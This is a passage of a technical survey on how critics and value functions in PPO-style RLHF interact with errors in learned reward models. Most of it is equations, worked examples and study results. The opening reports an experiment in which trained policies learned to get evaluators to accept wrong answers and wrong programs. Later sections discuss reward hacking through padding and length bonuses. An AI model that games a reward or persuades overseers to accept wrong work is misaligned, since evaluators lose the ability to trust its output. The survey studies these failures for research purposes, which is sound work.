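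For the story questions, the researchers trained against two reward models, one built for the task and one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. After training, people approved the answers 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. For programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little change in correctness, and people accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often.

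Researchers who later tried to build on this work traced much of the story result to faults in the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the policy received only the first 482, too few to answer most of the questions. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. Training therefore rewarded persuasive arguments for what were mostly guesses. In the reruns, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

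The reviewers repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, gave both networks the full story and let the policy reason before answering. This time the proxy reward and the accuracy rose together. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy was much lower, but it still did not fall during training as it had originally. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original fall, and the change of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. The reviewers did not repeat the human evaluations or test the task-specific reward model.

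The first author replied that many training systems shorten their inputs, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates evaluators who have no time to read it. That is a reasonable experiment, but the paper presented its set-up as ordinary RLHF and mentioned neither restriction. The story result is better evidence about training where neither the policy nor the reward model can check the facts than about ordinary RLHF.

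The programming result has fewer known flaws, although the length limit cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and the reviewers did not rerun that experiment. The reward was crude, but its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). The result is still some evidence that training on an easily satisfied check can produce wrong programs that people accept, though it comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model and ten student evaluators.

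## Can a value function learned from a wrong reward correct it?

A critic can average out random errors in the reward, but an accurate critic passes systematic errors on to the policy. When λ is 1, no critic changes the policy's average update. When λ is below 1, a critic can counteract a systematic error, but only by mispredicting the proxy reward in the right places. These results follow from the advantage formulas below, where $R$ is the proxy reward of a finished response, $R^*$ is its true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error, so $R = R^* + X$. The formulas omit the KL penalty, which does not depend on the reward model.

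### A baseline cannot change the average update

The policy's update follows the policy gradient, the direction of change in the parameters $\theta$ that raises the expected reward fastest. Each token contributes $\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is the direction that makes the token more probable, multiplied by its estimated advantage. Suppose that the advantage includes a baseline $b(s)$, a number that depends on the text so far but not on the next token. The average contribution of the baseline is

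$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step is to write the average as a sum over all possible next tokens, with the gradient of each log-probability written as the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. The division cancels the probability that weights each term in the average. This leaves the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, which is zero because they always sum to 1.

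For example, suppose a policy picks token A with probability 80% and token B with probability 20%, and a single logit controls the choice. Raising the logit changes the log-probability of A at a rate of +0.2 and that of B at a rate of −0.8. The average of these rates, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and multiplying it by a baseline of 5 or −100 still gives 0.

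Schulman and colleagues prove the result for baselines that depend on anything sampled before the current token. The critic can also read material hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution. Wei and colleagues note that this adds no bias as long as the material is independent of the current token, given the text so far.

At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, so the critic enters only as a baseline, and the average update is

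$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(R - V_\phi(s_t)\big)\Big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R^*] + \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[X]$$

The critic's prediction does not appear on the right-hand side, so the average update is the same whether the critic is untrained or predicts true quality perfectly. If the error $X$ has the same average for every response, its gradient is zero and it does no harm on average. If $X$ depends on a feature that the policy controls, the gradient pushes the policy towards that feature.

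Subtracting $X$ itself from the reward would fix the update. But $X$ depends on the tokens the policy chooses, so it is not a baseline, and subtracting it amounts to correcting the reward.

### How the critic's predictions replace the reward

When λ is below 1, the critic is more than a baseline. Collecting the terms of the GAE formula for a token that comes $k$ tokens before the last one gives

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{k} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda^{l-1}\,V_\phi(s_{t+l}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

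The first two terms are a weighted average of the actual reward and the critic's later predictions, with weights that add up to 1. The reward has weight $\lambda^k$, or $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ with a discount factor. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this weight is 0.60 at ten tokens before the end and 0.006 at a hundred. *VAPO* (ByteDance, 2025), which introduced the length-adaptive $\lambda$, gives the 0.006 figure as the reason for abandoning a fixed $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the weight is 0.37 at a hundred tokens before the end and 0.00004 at a thousand.

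*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual setting of 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate throughout an episode and make the return noisy. A language model normally gets a single score at the end instead.

Replacing the reward with predictions changes the average update only if the predictions are wrong. Let $V^\pi$ and $A^\pi$ be the true value and advantage under the proxy reward, and let $e(s) = V_\phi(s) - V^\pi(s)$ be the critic's prediction error. Then

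$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_t \mid s_t,a_t\big] = A^\pi(s_t,a_t) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda^{l-1}e(s_{t+l}) \,\Big|\, s_t,a_t\Big] - e(s_t)$$

The last term depends only on the text so far, so its contribution to the update averages to zero, like that of any other baseline. If the critic is accurate, the middle term is also zero. This leaves $A^\pi$, which contains the reward model's systematic error, and the average update is the same at every λ.

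To cancel the reward model's error, the middle term would have to be equal and opposite to it. In other words, the critic would have to predict too little reward for the responses that the reward model overrates, and by about the right amount. Its training pushes the other way. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average reward of the responses that continue from the same text:

$$V_\phi(s) \to \mathbb{E}[R \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[R^* \mid s] + \mathbb{E}[X \mid s]$$

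Averaging removes errors that can't be predicted from the text so far, because positive and negative errors cancel. It doesn't remove errors tied to a recognisable feature, and the better the critic fits its target, the more accurately it reproduces those errors.

### A worked example with padding

Suppose a policy's first token commits it to either a short answer or a padded one, each with probability 50%. Both answers have a quality of 0.5, but the reward model adds 0.4 for padding, so the short answer gets a proxy reward of 0.5 and the padded one gets 0.9. The remaining tokens affect neither quality nor reward.

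An accurate critic predicts 0.7 before the first token, then 0.9 if the answer is padded and 0.5 if it is short. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage of choosing padding is the change in the prediction, $0.9 - 0.7 = +0.2$. At $\lambda = 1$ it is the final reward minus the first prediction, which is also +0.2. The short answer gets −0.2 in both cases. The policy therefore learns to pad, even though padding doesn't improve the answer.

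As padding becomes more common, the critic's first prediction rises, which lowers the advantages of padded and short answers equally. When 90% of answers are padded, the prediction is 0.86, the advantage of padding is only +0.04, and the advantage of a short answer is −0.36. The critic has not absorbed the bonus, because the gap between the two advantages is still 0.4, and that gap determines how strongly each update favours padding over a short answer.

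If the score of each finished response also includes a random error of +0.5 or −0.5, with equal probability, the accurate critic's predictions stay the same because the error averages to zero. At $\lambda = 1$, the full error reaches the first token, so the advantage of choosing padding is +0.7 for half of the padded answers and −0.3 for the other half. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is +0.2 every time because only the last token receives the error. At $\lambda = 0.95$, with a hundred tokens after the first, the error in the first token's advantage shrinks from 0.5 to 0.003.

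Finally, suppose there is no random error and the critic cannot detect padding, so it predicts 0.7 at every point in both answers. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of choosing padding is $0.7 - 0.7 = 0$, and the +0.2 appears at the last token instead. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage of choosing padding is still +0.2, as the baseline proof implies.

| Critic and reward | λ | Advantage of choosing padding | Advantage of the padded answer's last token |
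|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate critic | 1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Accurate critic | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Accurate critic, random error of ±0.5 | 1 | +0.7 or −0.3 | ±0.5 |
| Accurate critic, random error of ±0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | ±0.5 |
| Critic that cannot detect padding | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Critic that cannot detect padding | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |

The bonus moves to another token because the one-step errors along a response always add up to $R - V_\phi(s_1)$, the final reward minus the first prediction. If the critic detected the padding halfway through the answer, its prediction would jump from 0.7 to 0.9 there, and that token would get the +0.2.

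Whether the bonus does harm depends on which token earns it. In this example, the last token gets +0.2 whichever token the policy picks, so the bonus acts as a baseline and has no effect on average. If the last token itself earned the bonus, the critic could not cancel it, because the last token always receives the full reward.

Intermediate values of λ correct the error only partly. Suppose the padded answer has a hundred tokens after the first, the short one has twenty, and the critic still predicts 0.7 throughout. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage of choosing padding falls from +0.2 to +0.001, but the advantage of choosing the short answer only changes from −0.2 to −0.07, because its reward comes after fewer tokens and λ shrinks it less. The gap is now 0.07 instead of 0.4, so the policy still learns to pad, at about a fifth of the original rate.

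### Two conflicting claims

Two recent papers make claims about value models and reward errors that seem incompatible. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that value estimates resist reward hacking because they act as a baseline and leave the objective unchanged in expectation. *VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a strong value model can correct noisy rewards and so act as an "active noise regulator". A value model that leaves the objective unchanged cannot remove a systematic error from it.

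Shan and colleagues compare critics with process reward models, which change the objective. If such a model gives 0.1 for every reasoning step that looks correct, a policy can earn an extra point by writing ten trivial steps. A policy cannot collect a critic's predictions this way at $\lambda = 1$. If a passage raises the prediction by 0.3 without raising the final reward, the sum of the later one-step errors is 0.3 lower, so the two effects cancel.

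Schulman and colleagues connect this to an older result on reward shaping. Adding the change in any function of the state to the reward at each step leaves the advantages the same. In this view, GAE uses the critic as the shaping function and λ as an extra discount on the shaped rewards.

Shan and colleagues train with $\lambda = 1$, so their claim holds for their method, apart from the effects of clipping and normalisation. But this setting protects only against the critic's errors. If the reward model overrates padding, the policy learns to pad just as it would without a critic. Their experiments check mathematical answers automatically, so they do not test what happens when the reward is wrong.

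The protection disappears when λ is below 1 and the critic is inaccurate. Suppose a confident opening raises the critic's prediction by 0.3, and the prediction falls back a hundred tokens later. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the fall has a weight of only 0.006, so the opening gets an advantage of about +0.298 and training reinforces it. With an accurate critic, the opening would not raise the prediction.

Yuan and colleagues observed an inaccurate critic misleading a policy in this way. They trained a model on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker that was unlikely to favour any particular length. Their critic started as a copy of a reward model that tended to score less complete text lower, so its predictions rose as a response grew. This gave early tokens a large positive advantage whatever they contained. The policy's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. Pretraining the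 critic on responses from a fixed policy, and using $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, raised the score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0. The policy's λ stayed below 1 throughout.

The same paper argues that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. The derivation correctly drops the baseline term, $-V_\phi(s_t)$, but the value function's predictions for later states remain in the formula unless $\lambda = 1$, so the argument holds only in that case.

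A small change in $\lambda$ can allow the critic's errors to affect training. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems the model could already solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly full reward. With a modified form of clipping, training was stable at $\lambda = 1$ but unstable at 0.99. Limiting the critic's predictions to the possible range of rewards, 0 to 1, made training stable again.

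Zhu and colleagues are right about random error when $\lambda$ is below 1. In the padding example, an accurate critic at $\lambda = 0$ removes all the random error from the first token's advantage. This makes learning less noisy but does not change its average direction, because the random error already averaged out.

They also claim that a stronger value model reduces length hacking, in which a policy writes longer responses to exploit the reward model. But a bonus for length is a systematic error, and the VRPO critic learns from returns computed with the same noisy reward, so an accurate critic would reproduce the bonus. VRPO also adds training objectives that limit what the critic retains from the text, and these could make it behave like the critic that cannot detect padding. That would reduce the bonus for early tokens if $\lambda$ is below 1. At $\lambda = 1$, any improvement would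 have to come from lower variance or from clipping and normalisation.

### Finite batches, normalisation and clipping

The baseline proof holds for an average over unlimited responses under a plain policy gradient. In practice, training uses a few hundred or a few thousand responses per update, and most systems also normalise the advantages and clip the objective.

With a finite batch, reducing noise is useful in itself. In the padding example at $\lambda = 1$, averaging over 100 padded answers reduces the random error from 0.5 to a typical size of 0.05. An accurate critic at $\lambda = 0$ achieves more than this with a single answer. Wei and colleagues express the trade-off as

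$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat{g}_B - g\|^2\big] = \|b\|^2 + \frac{V}{B}$$

Here $\hat{g}_B$ is the gradient estimated from $B$ responses, $g$ is the true policy gradient, $b$ is the bias that the advantage estimates introduce, and $V$ is the variance from a single response. Larger batches reduce the variance but not the bias. The true gradient $g$ is that of the reward the system receives, so the reward model's error is part of $g$ itself. Measured against the gradient of true quality, $g^*$, the error has three parts:

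$$\hat{g}_B - g^* = (g - g^*) + b + \text{noise}$$

More responses reduce the noise, and a more accurate critic reduces both the noise and the bias. Neither affects $g - g^*$, the part of the error that comes from the reward model.

The order of the updates also matters. The proof requires predictions that do not depend on the tokens being judged, so PPO computes the advantages before it trains the critic on the new batch. Schulman and colleagues note that if the critic were trained first, it could memorise the batch and predict every reward exactly. All the one-step errors would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the reward model, whether its scores were right or wrong.

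GRPO slightly breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response being judged, because its group average includes that response's reward. If the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation, this multiplies the average update by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, or 7/8 for a group of eight, and leaves its direction unchanged.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. When rewards are binary, the advantage of a rewarded response is $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of rewarded and unrewarded responses in the group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that this value doesn't depend on the content of the response. If only one response in a group of eight is rewarded, and that reward is false, the response gets an advantage of 2.65. A correct answer in a group of eight with six correct answers gets 0.58. A false reward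 can therefore have an unusually large effect on hard prompts, where real successes are rare.

PPO systems often normalise advantages over the whole batch instead. Qi and colleagues object that advantages should shrink as the policy approaches its optimum, and that dividing by their standard deviation prevents them from shrinking and amplifies noise. The division also amplifies systematic error. Suppose the policy in the padding example already pads 99% of its answers. With an accurate critic, the first-token advantages are +0.004 for padding and −0.396 for the short answer, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Normalising over these advantages alone changes them to +0.1 and −9.9, so training eliminates the last short answers about 25 times as fast.

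Qi and colleagues also object to subtracting the batch average, because doing so can make a small positive advantage negative. Subtracting a constant has no effect on average, by the baseline proof, so this is mainly a concern for individual updates.

With clipping, the choice of baseline affects even the average update. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of a batch, when the old and new probabilities are equal. On later steps, the sign of the advantage determines which limit applies. Suppose a token's probability has already risen by 30% and its response has a reward of 0.9. If the critic predicted 0.7, the advantage is positive and clipping stops any further increase. If it predicted 1.0, the advantage is negative and the update lowers the probability.

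This effect of clipping is unlikely to correct reward errors. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied training in which a coin flip decided every reward. The advantages then average zero, but clipping still made the policy's outputs less varied and the policy more confident, whether or not its answers were right. The researchers derived a bound on the size of the effect and concluded from it that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

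However, clipping can delay the spread of an error because the limit is proportional to the token's current probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points before it reaches the limit, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2 points. If a rare token that triggers a false reward gained the full 20% with every batch, it would take 22 batches to go from 1% to 50%.

### What the critic would need in order to correct a systematic error

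Suppose the longer answer in the example contained a useful explanation instead of padding, and its true quality was 0.9. The extra 0.4 in its reward would then be deserved, but the policy's probabilities, the rewards and the accurate critic's predictions would be the same as before. A method that uses only these numbers therefore cannot remove the undeserved bonus for padding without also removing the deserved bonus for the explanation. The critic that could not detect padding would also remove the deserved bonus if it could not detect explanations.

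The text of the two answers differs, and a critic that started as a pretrained language model may contain information from outside the reward that distinguishes padding from explanation. But training on squared error overrides that information wherever it conflicts with the reward, unless another part of the training preserves it.

Giving the critic a reference answer does not solve the problem by itself. As Qi and colleagues point out, the prompt already determines the reference answer, so the ideal prediction does not change and still includes the padding bonus. Limiting predictions to the range of possible rewards does not remove the bonus either, because 0.9 is within that range.

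Other kinds of outside information can correct some errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* uses estimates of how often a checker accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. Its correction recovers the gradient of the correct reward on average with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, but only approximately with standard GRPO. These error rates would not be enough to correct the padding example, because they do not identify padding as the feature that earns an undeserved reward. Another option is to record which responses the reward model was trained on and lower the value of responses unlike them. This could counteract extrapolation error, but not a bonus for padding that the reward model had learned from its training data.

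## How accurate are the value functions of language models?

The value functions, or critics, of language models are often inaccurate. They learn to tell easy problems from hard ones and successful responses from failures, but they are much worse at recognising which step of a response raised or lowered its chance of success. Almost all the measurements come from tasks with automatic checks, so they show how well critics predict a roughly correct reward.

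### Measuring a critic

The most direct test stops a response part-way, has the policy finish it many times and averages the rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this average estimates the true value, which is the policy's chance of success from that point. So many continuations are expensive, and training systems usually track explained variance instead, where $G$ is the reward that the response actually earned:

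$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(G - V_\phi(s)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

A critic that predicts every outcome exactly scores 1, and one that always predicts the same number scores 0. If the score is negative, subtracting the critic's predictions makes the advantages noisier than subtracting a constant would.

Even the exact value function normally has an explained variance below 1, because the outcome of an unfinished response is uncertain. If a policy solves half of its problems 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the rewards have a variance of 0.25, of which only 0.09 comes from differences between problems. A critic that predicts every problem's success rate exactly therefore has an explained variance of 0.36 at the prompt, and it needs no information about individual steps to reach that score. Explained variance also doesn't detect constant errors, since adding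 0.3 to every prediction leaves it unchanged.

A critic can also have high explained variance without predicting the reward, because a target that includes the critic's own earlier predictions can be easy to fit. Qi and colleagues saw explained variance approach 1 with a target λ of 0.99 while the policy's training remained unstable. When they used the final reward as the target, explained variance fell to a plausible level and training became steadier.

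Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *EVPO* that at λ = 1, explained variance is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, and the policy's updates were unusually large. In another game, they added random noise to a fully trained critic's predictions, and performance fell steadily as the noise grew. Their method uses the critic only when explained variance is positive, and otherwise subtracts the group's average reward. Its best success rate on Sokoban was 60%, compared with 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. On mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 42% for their method, 37% for PPO and 38% for GRPO.

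Some critics are inaccurate because they learn too slowly. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work at a command line, reports exploratory runs with a 27-billion-parameter model in which the critic's explained variance was −39, meaning that the variance of its errors was 40 times that of the rewards. Raising the critic's learning rate from 10 times the policy's to 20 times brought explained variance to +0.11.

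### Early measurements

*VinePPO* (2024) showed that a critic with high explained variance can still rank individual steps poorly. The critics in its PPO runs on mathematics problems had an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and estimated the true value of each from 256 continuations. For most of training, the critic picked the best step about as often as random guessing would. Its errors also grew as solutions went on. The researchers suspect that it had memorised typical openings and generalised poorly to the more varied text that followed.

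VinePPO replaces the critic with the average reward of nine new continuations sampled from each step. Each update of the 7-billion-parameter model took up to twice as long as in PPO, but the model reached PPO's best accuracy with about a third of the updates and two-thirds of the training time.

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, pretrains the critic before the policy starts to learn. They found that the critic's loss falls quickly as its predictions reach the right range, then more slowly, which they interpret as the critic learning which tokens help. Pretraining the critic for 50 steps led to a mathematics competition score of 20.6, compared with 30.1 for 100 steps and 25.1 for 150. They attribute the decline after 100 steps to overfitting. They did not check the critic's predictions against repeated continuations.

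### Do larger critics predict better?

Shan and colleagues froze a policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, to separate the critic's accuracy from the rest of training. They then trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the policy's chance of solving mathematics problems, using ten random seeds for each size. They tested the critics on 14,190 partial solutions and estimated the true chance of success from 16 continuations of each. The critics' error was about the same at every size but varied sharply between seeds.

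Their explanation comes from complexity theory. A standard critic scores a text in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Earlier theoretical work shows that such a network, if its numerical precision is limited, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can solve. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, including some that seem to need many sequential steps. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose value functions are as hard to compute as anything in P. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, a critic of fixed depth cannot compute all of these value functions, however wide it is. A critic that writes out intermediate reasoning can take more sequential steps, which removes this limit.

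The argument shows that some value functions cannot be estimated accurately, but it does not show that the value of a half-finished mathematics solution is one of them. The constructed problems also concern the value under the best possible policy, whereas a critic estimates the value under the current one. Shan and colleagues acknowledge a gap between theory and practice, since the theory allows much longer reasoning than is practical for a real critic.

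Their alternative is a generative critic, a language model that reasons about the partial solution and then rates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. It gives one value per segment of about 120 tokens. The prompt includes the policy's size and its recent average reward, because the value of a partial solution depends on which policy will finish it. When GPT-5 predicted the policy's success without any training for the task, its mean squared error was 0.164 without this information and 0.129 with it. The generative critic was first trained to imitate GPT-5's reasoning, and then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward $1-(r-\hat v)^2$, where $r$ is the outcome and $\hat v$ the prediction. This second stage reduced its error from 0.137 to 0.051.

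Unlike the standard critics, the generative ones became more accurate with size and varied little between seeds. On problems like those in training, their error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for a standard critic. These figures correspond to typical errors of 23 and 26 percentage points, although noise in the reference values accounts for part of both. The advantage was larger on unfamiliar material. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the generative critics' error was 0.030, compared with 0.058 for a standard critic.

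Shan and colleagues also repeated the test of choosing between possible next steps:

| Candidates | Chance | Standard critic picks the best | Generative critic picks the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

Both critics beat chance, but the generative critic still misses the best of eight candidates two times out of three.

The generative critic had a small effect on the trained policy. The policy trained with it averaged 51.9% over six mathematics benchmarks. Three runs of VC-PPO with a standard critic averaged 50.4%, 51.2% and 50.9%, and three runs of GRPO averaged between 49.5% and 50.2%. The result for the generative critic comes from a single run, and nearly all of its lead over VC-PPO comes from two of the six benchmarks. Each update with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO update.

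### Value flattening

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (September 2026) attributes the critic's poor predictions to how it is trained rather than to its architecture. The researchers took 64 responses from a Qwen3-4B-Base policy and estimated the true value at 19 points in each by running at least 128 continuations from every point. The true value often changed sharply between neighbouring points, for example after a mistake, but the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The researchers call this value flattening. During training, the critic became better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less and less within each response.

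Flattening removes much of the reason for having a critic. If the critic's prediction is the same throughout a response, every token gets the same advantage at λ = 1, as in GRPO. At λ = 0, every token except the last gets an advantage close to zero.

The paper gives two causes. One is that every partial version of a response has the same target, the final reward $R$. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the average prediction over the response, the critic's average loss per token splits into two parts:

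$$\mathrm{mean}_t\big[(v_t-R)^2\big] = (\bar v-R)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_t(v_t)$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalises any change in them. For example, suppose a critic predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as a response improves, and the response then receives a reward of 1. The loss is 0.31, of which 0.06 comes from the variance. If the critic had predicted 0.5 throughout, the loss would have been only 0.25.

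The other cause is that neighbouring partial responses differ by a single token, so the critic represents them almost identically and they produce almost the same gradient. Training on every token therefore repeats similar updates many times, which pulls neighbouring predictions together.

The variance penalty cannot fully explain the flattening, because the formula describes one response with one outcome. When the squared error is averaged over many continuations of the same text, it is lowest at the true value, however sharply that value changes. Flattening probably also depends on limited data. Most long partial responses appear only once in the critic's training data, with a single outcome, so the critic has to estimate how much of that outcome to attribute to each part.

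The remedy, called SP³O, applies the critic's loss at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy's objective stays the same. Compared with ordinary PPO, this reduced the error in the critic's within-response predictions by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. The trained policies also improved, as these average percentages of correct answers show:

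| Model | Benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | General reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | General reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

The results depended heavily on the number and placement of the points. With three randomly placed points, the smaller model scored 36.6% in mathematics, slightly worse than with ordinary PPO, even though three random points limit the variance penalty as much as three fixed ones. With 16 or more points, most of the benefit disappeared. Leaving out the extra point near the end of long responses lowered the score by only 1.5 percentage points but raised the rate of repetitive output from 1% to 18%.

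SP³O achieves its gains without changing the architecture, which suggests that limited expressiveness is at most part of the problem Shan and colleagues identified. Neither study combines a generative critic with sparse training.

### When is an inaccurate critic still useful?

An inaccurate critic can still help if it removes more noise than it adds bias. Wei and colleagues measured this trade-off by comparing the direction of each method's updates with the true policy gradient. An estimator's alignment, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between its average update and the true gradient, so 1 means the same direction. Its noise scale, $\nu$, is the variance of the update from one response divided by the squared length of the average update. With $B$ responses per update, the expected cosine is approximately

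$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot raise the cosine above the alignment $c$. Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, and GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. With 100 responses, the expected cosine is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. The two are equal at 1,500 responses. With 10,000 responses, the expected cosine is 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO.

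Wei and colleagues then looked for this crossover in training. They used two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run (HalfCheetah), and gave language models mathematics problems and command-line tasks. PPO used the length-adaptive λ, where a lower α means relying more on the critic. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO was ahead or PPO was no longer ahead. They counted a lead only if it exceeded twice the standard error.

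| Task | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
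| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Level at 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Command line | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

PPO's advantage at small batch sizes was modest for language models. In mathematics, its best variant led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with 4 or 16 responses per update. In command-line tasks, it led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 responses per update. Each setting in the command-line tasks had only one training run.

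The table also shows why λ matters. Larger batches do not remove the bias from heavy reliance on the critic, and GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 in six of the seven settings where that variant was tested. In the two language-model tasks, GRPO never overtook the variants that relied less on the critic. In HalfCheetah, where the researchers could estimate the true gradient from about two million simulated episodes, every version of PPO had lower alignment than GRPO from update 500 onwards. PPO also had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. The alignment of PPO with α = 0.1 worsened as training went on.

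Using the critic only as a baseline (λ = 1) gave almost the same scores in the control tasks as α = 1.5. Yuan and colleagues found a much larger effect on long mathematical responses. Their competition score was 29.4 with a policy λ of 1, 41.9 with 0.99, and 34.3 with 0.9. Relying a little on a pretrained critic evidently removed harmful noise, but relying on it more added more of the critic's errors.

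Critics help more on longer tasks because one final reward has to guide more decisions. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200 actions. Wei and colleagues did not measure alignment or noise scale in the same way for their language models, so this explanation is better established for the control tasks.

### Which reward do these studies measure accuracy against?

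All of these studies measure the critic against the reward used in training, which for language models usually comes from an automatic check.

| Study | Reward in training | What the critic's predictions were compared with |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Correct final answer | Average reward of 256 continuations |
| Yuan and colleagues | Correct final answer | Rewards of sampled responses |
| Pan and colleagues | Success at the task | Rewards of sampled responses |
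| Shan and colleagues | Correct final answer | Average reward of 16 or 32 continuations |
| *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* | Correct final answer | Average reward of 128 to 256 continuations |
| Qi and colleagues | Mainly correct final answer | Final reward of each response |
| Wei and colleagues | Correct answer, hidden tests or simulator score | Rewards of sampled responses |

More continuations make the reference less noisy, but they don't make the reward more valid. Predicting the reward is almost the same as predicting whether the policy will succeed when the reward comes from a sound check for correct answers, but not when it comes from a learned reward model. In that case, explained variance can favour the wrong critic. In the earlier padding example, where the reward model gives 0.9 and 0.5 to two equally good answers, a critic that predicts those scores after the first token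 has an explained variance of 1. A critic that predicts the answers' true quality gives both the same value, so its explained variance is 0 and the rule in EVPO would switch it off.

Critics may also be less accurate with learned reward models than these results suggest. Reward-model scores are usually unbounded, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that very large rewards make the critic harder to train.

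If a more accurate critic helps the policy raise its reward faster, it should also help the policy exploit a flawed reward faster. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation can turn small errors in a reward into systematic exploitation. In Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy experiment, the gold reward peaked at a certain distance from the starting model. A better critic might bring the policy to that peak in fewer updates, in which case stopping earlier would avoid the harm. It might also change the peak's height, because with less noisy updates, less of the distance might come from changes that affect neither reward.

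No published experiment seems to have directly tested how a critic's accuracy affects reward hacking. One could test this by training policies against the same flawed reward model, with critics that differ only in accuracy, and tracking a gold reward throughout.

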